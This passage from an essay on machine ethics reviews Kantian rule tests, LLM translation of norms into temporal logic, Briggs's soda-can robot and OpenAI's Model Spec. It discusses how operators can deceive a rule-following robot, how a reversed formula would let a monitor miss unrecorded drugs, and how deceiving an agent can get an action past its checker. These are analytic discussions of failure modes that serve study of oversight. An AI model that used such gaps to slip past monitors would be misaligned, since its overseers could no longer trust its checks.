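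Hooker and Kim object that such scores do not carry over to other cases. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 shareholders by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. The system would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to forbid this, although −2 would be enough for one shareholder. They also cite evidence that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's.

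### Generating rules with a test

Immanuel Kant's formula of universal law is a way to test a rule without asking for anyone's intuitions. It allows people to act only on a maxim that they could will to be a universal law. A maxim is a personal principle such as "I will do this act for this purpose". In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) considered three ways for a machine to apply the formula. It could check maxims for consistency, reason with common-sense defaults, or treat deliberation as revising a set of beliefs to make them coherent. Powers had already worried, in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, that a bare consistency test might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims.

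Hooker and Kim's version tests an "action plan", which consists of an action A and the reasons C that an agent takes as sufficient for it. The plan of agent a is generalisable only if:

◇ possible(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

Here "possible" means physically possible, and ◇ means that the agent can rationally believe the statement after it. The agent must be able to rationally believe that they could still act for these reasons if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way.

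Suppose an ambulance driver who is running late wants to use the siren although there is no emergency. The test goes as follows:

1. The driver's reasons are that it is important to be on time, that they will be late without the siren, and that they can get away with using it.
2. Suppose that every ambulance driver with these reasons uses the siren.
3. The city would notice and start monitoring its drivers.
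4. The driver could then no longer get away with it, so one of the reasons would be false.
5. The driver can't rationally believe that the reasons and the general practice could exist together, so the plan fails.

The driver could try to pass the test by describing the plan more narrowly, as using the siren only when heavy traffic would make them late for an appointment with their boss. This happens so rarely that the city might never react. Hooker and Kim rule this out by requiring the reasons to be as general as the agent's actual reasoning. A driver who would also use the siren when late to collect their children has the broader plan. A program can apply this requirement only if it has information about what the driver would do in other cases. Hooker and Kim leave this to the human programmer, whom they treat as the agent responsible for the machine's rules.

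The test can also forbid harmless plans. Suppose a hospital robot uses the back lift for deliveries because that lift is usually empty. If everyone with a delivery did the same, the lift would usually not be empty, so the plan fails the test. The plan "use whichever lift is least busy" passes, so the verdict again depends on how someone describes the robot's reasons.

Hooker and Kim add a principle of autonomy, which forbids interfering with other people's ethical action plans. Under this principle, notifying the supervisor does not violate the patient's autonomy, because the patient's wish that the supervisor not know is a preference and not a plan. This reverses the Andersons' assumption without appealing to intuition, but it depends on a view of privacy that many patients would dispute.

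*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh 2022) implements a Kantian test in the theorem prover Isabelle, adding about 100 lines to an existing version of Carmo and Jones's logic. A maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal, and the test prohibits it if the act would no longer achieve the goal once everyone acted on the maxim. Singh reports that the program forbids lying, but permits joking and permits lying to a murderer who comes to the door and conceals the plan to kill. The program passes all eight of Singh's tests for faithfulness to Kantian ethics, while an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passes two. Singh developed the program against those same tests, so they are not independent evidence.

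One of the printed definitions undermines these results. A maxim must be "well-formed", which is meant to exclude empty maxims such as eating breakfast, when one eats breakfast, in order to eat breakfast. The definition requires that, in every world, the circumstances do not imply the act. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the agent of a well-formed maxim never performs the act in any world. There is then no world where everyone acts on the maxim, so every well-formed maxim trivially fails the test of what happens if everyone does, and is prohibited. The proof that joking is permissible also assumes a well-formed maxim, so it can succeed only because its assumptions contradict one another. Singh presumably meant that the circumstances do not guarantee the act, which requires only one world where they hold and the agent doesn't act.

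Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, works through a false promise. Karli wants to promise to repay Jan, with no intention of doing so, to get money for a trip. The proof uses three background facts:

- Someone else also wants money for a trip.
- A promise gets the money only if the other person believes it.
- People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

If everyone who wanted travel money made false promises, someone would make one, nobody would believe promises, and Karli's promise would not get her the money. But Karli, in acting on her maxim, treats her promise as a means of getting it. This is a contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible.

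The third fact is so strong that the result does not depend on the universal law. Karli's own false promise is enough to make everyone stop believing promises, so her maxim contradicts itself even if nobody else adopts it. If the background facts also included a single false promise by a stranger, the same steps would make honest promises impermissible. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional lies and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

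Olson also derives a duty to help someone at some point. Like the duty to stop smoking, it has no deadline, so Karli can never violate it.

### Learning facts and translating rules

A machine that learned its norms only from behaviour would copy people's faults. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, picked up racist language from Twitter users. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue more generally that facts about what people do or approve of can't by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. In their hybrid approach, humans state the principles and machine learning supplies the facts. For a plan to use the siren on every ambulance trip, the generalisation principle produces the "test proposition" that sirens could still speed up ambulances if every ambulance always used one. If the data indicate that most drivers would then ignore sirens, the proposition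 is false and the plan is unethical.

This gives learning a clear role, but what the machine has learned may make no difference to what a principle requires. In another example from Kim and colleagues, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows close behind. They conclude that the driver must brake, because driving on is certain to interfere with the pedestrian's plans, while braking might not cause a crash. Their test depends only on whether a safe outcome is possible, so a learned estimate that braking would kill the people behind nine times out of ten would not change the conclusion.

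Machines can also take norms from written rules. According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), large language models are now the most common tool for translating sentences into temporal logic, and they outperform earlier neural translators. They still make errors, which matter a great deal when the sentences state norms.

A common error is to mistake permissions for duties. *PolicyKG* (2026) had a small language model, Mistral 7B, classify 443 rules from institutional policies as obligations, permissions or prohibitions. The model was right 86.9% of the time, but it classified 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations, partly because "may" is ambiguous. With this error, a customer who may return a product within 30 days would have a duty to return it. A simple statistical classifier that counted words and looked for markers such as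 "must" was right 90.3% of the time.

Translation can also reverse a conditional. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that language models often translated requirements correctly after seeing a few examples, including one rated hard that every model got right, but that they often reversed "if" and "then" in another. Suppose the hospital's rule is that if the robot gives a drug, it must later record the dose. The reversed formula means that if the robot records a dose, it must later give a drug. A robot that gives drugs and never records them satisfies the reversed formula, so a monitor would report nothing wrong.

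Translations are also difficult to score. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) tests translation into ATL, the logic that Broersen used for deadlines. A sentence can have several correct readings, and a correct formula may use different names from the reference answer, so the evaluation accepts exact matches and uses another language model to judge the rest. A hospital would still need a person to check the formulas. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a system called TR2MTL, where a language model translates traffic rules into temporal logic with a human in the loop.

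A model could skip the translation and reason from the sentences directly. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even the best models it tested were often inconsistent on basic steps, such as inferring that whatever is obligatory is permitted (axiom D in SDL). Negation was particularly hard for them, and the subject matter of an argument affected whether they judged it valid. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results may not describe current ones.

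### One rule about soda cans

Even a correct rule can fail if the machine does not know when it applies. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs imagines a robot whose only rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The operator wants the robot to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else. Briggs improves the robot after each failure.

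| Robot | What it can do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Refuses the order "knock down the red tower" | The operator positions it in front of the tower and orders it to go straight |
| GI-1 | Foresees that going straight will knock down the tower | The operator tells it that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green |
| GI-2 | Trusts its sensors over the operator | The operator claims that the owner has given them the tower |
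| GI/PS-1 | Stops believing an operator who gives an unethical order | An operator who mixed up the towers can't explain the mistake, and the robot becomes useless |

M1 has no information about side effects. A programmer can add the fact that driving into a tower knocks it down, but the red tower might be hidden behind another, or a neighbouring tower might fall on it. If the programmer lists every such possibility, the robot may spend all its time checking them. Briggs connects this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of the frame problem, which is how a machine can find the relevant consequences of an action without checking all the irrelevant ones. The event calculus solves only a narrower problem, because designers still have to specify which events end which conditions.

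The later robots also need to understand other minds well enough to work out whether the operator is lying, mistaken or telling the truth. Briggs suggests that the robot could ask, for example by pointing out that going straight will knock down the red tower. An honest operator would then correct the order, but a dishonest one could lie again.

The rule covers every case in the room, and a theorem prover with the right facts would always give the right answer. These failures show that a complete rule is not enough for correct behaviour without the right facts. A learned policy would need the same facts, so the failures are not an argument for replacing rules with learning.

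### Can people decide the doubtful cases?

One reply is to restrict the machine to a narrow domain and refer doubtful cases to humans. A hospital robot that only delivers medicine has far fewer side effects to consider than a general assistant. The Andersons would not let a machine choose where ethicists disagree, and the 2006 prover proposal relied on a human overseer. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed letting an operator override a military robot's ethical rules and recording who did so. He also suggested a "guilt" counter that makes the robot more cautious after it learns that it has acted wrongly.

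Referral works only if the machine can recognise a doubtful case. GI-1 did not recognise one when it drove into the tower, because it believed the tower was green. Arkin's override would give the decision to the operator who was trying to deceive the robot, although the record might deter them. Hooker and Kim add that refusing to choose is a choice, which matters if a patient is waiting for pain relief.

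The reply is still a good one for machines that can safely stop and whose surroundings people control, because engineers can list the important side effects and test for them. It is much weaker for an agent that can browse the web, send messages and run programs on a user's behalf, since nobody can list in advance everything such an agent might affect.

### Rules in prose

The 2006 case for formal codes assumed that machines could not work directly with natural language. Language models now do, and their developers write rules for them in prose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework" for model behaviour, but it is formal only in being official. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene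 su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the limits and that models should use judgement when they do not fully understand what people want. For example, a model helping someone compare job offers may assume that they still want the predictable hours they mentioned in an earlier conversation, if it states this assumption and lets them correct it. A formal code would need a rule for which preferences carry over between conversations.

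The Model Spec has some of the structure of a defeasible logic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the highest-level instructions can come only from the document itself, that users can explicitly override some lower-level instructions, and that context can override the weakest. But he also notes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what to do in hard cases. The update also moved the principle of controlling side effects down to the level that users can override, so in Briggs's room the operator who wants the tower down could override it. Minimising harm would still count against knocking the tower over, but the model would have to judge by how much.

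According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Nobody can prove that a model complies with a value such as care, because the Spec does not define exactly what would violate that value.

A formal version adds that precision. In the instruction "record each dose promptly unless the patient needs you", for example, "promptly" might become "within ten minutes", which a monitor can check. A prover could look for conflicts with the hospital's other rules. The prover would also make the same inferences every time, including the one from obligation to permission that language models got wrong in 2025.

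The drawback is that the designer has to list what counts as the patient needing the robot. A language model could recognise that a choking patient needs help even if nobody had thought of choking, while a robot following a formal rule that left choking off the list would finish the record instead. A formal rule may also be precise but wrong, as the reversed conditional was.

It therefore makes sense to give an agent its general instructions in prose and to formalise only the few limits that people can define clearly and check from outside the agent, as AgenticRei does. The checker still needs correct facts, such as whether a file contains regulated data. If it relies on the agent to label the file, someone who deceives the agent can also get past the checker.
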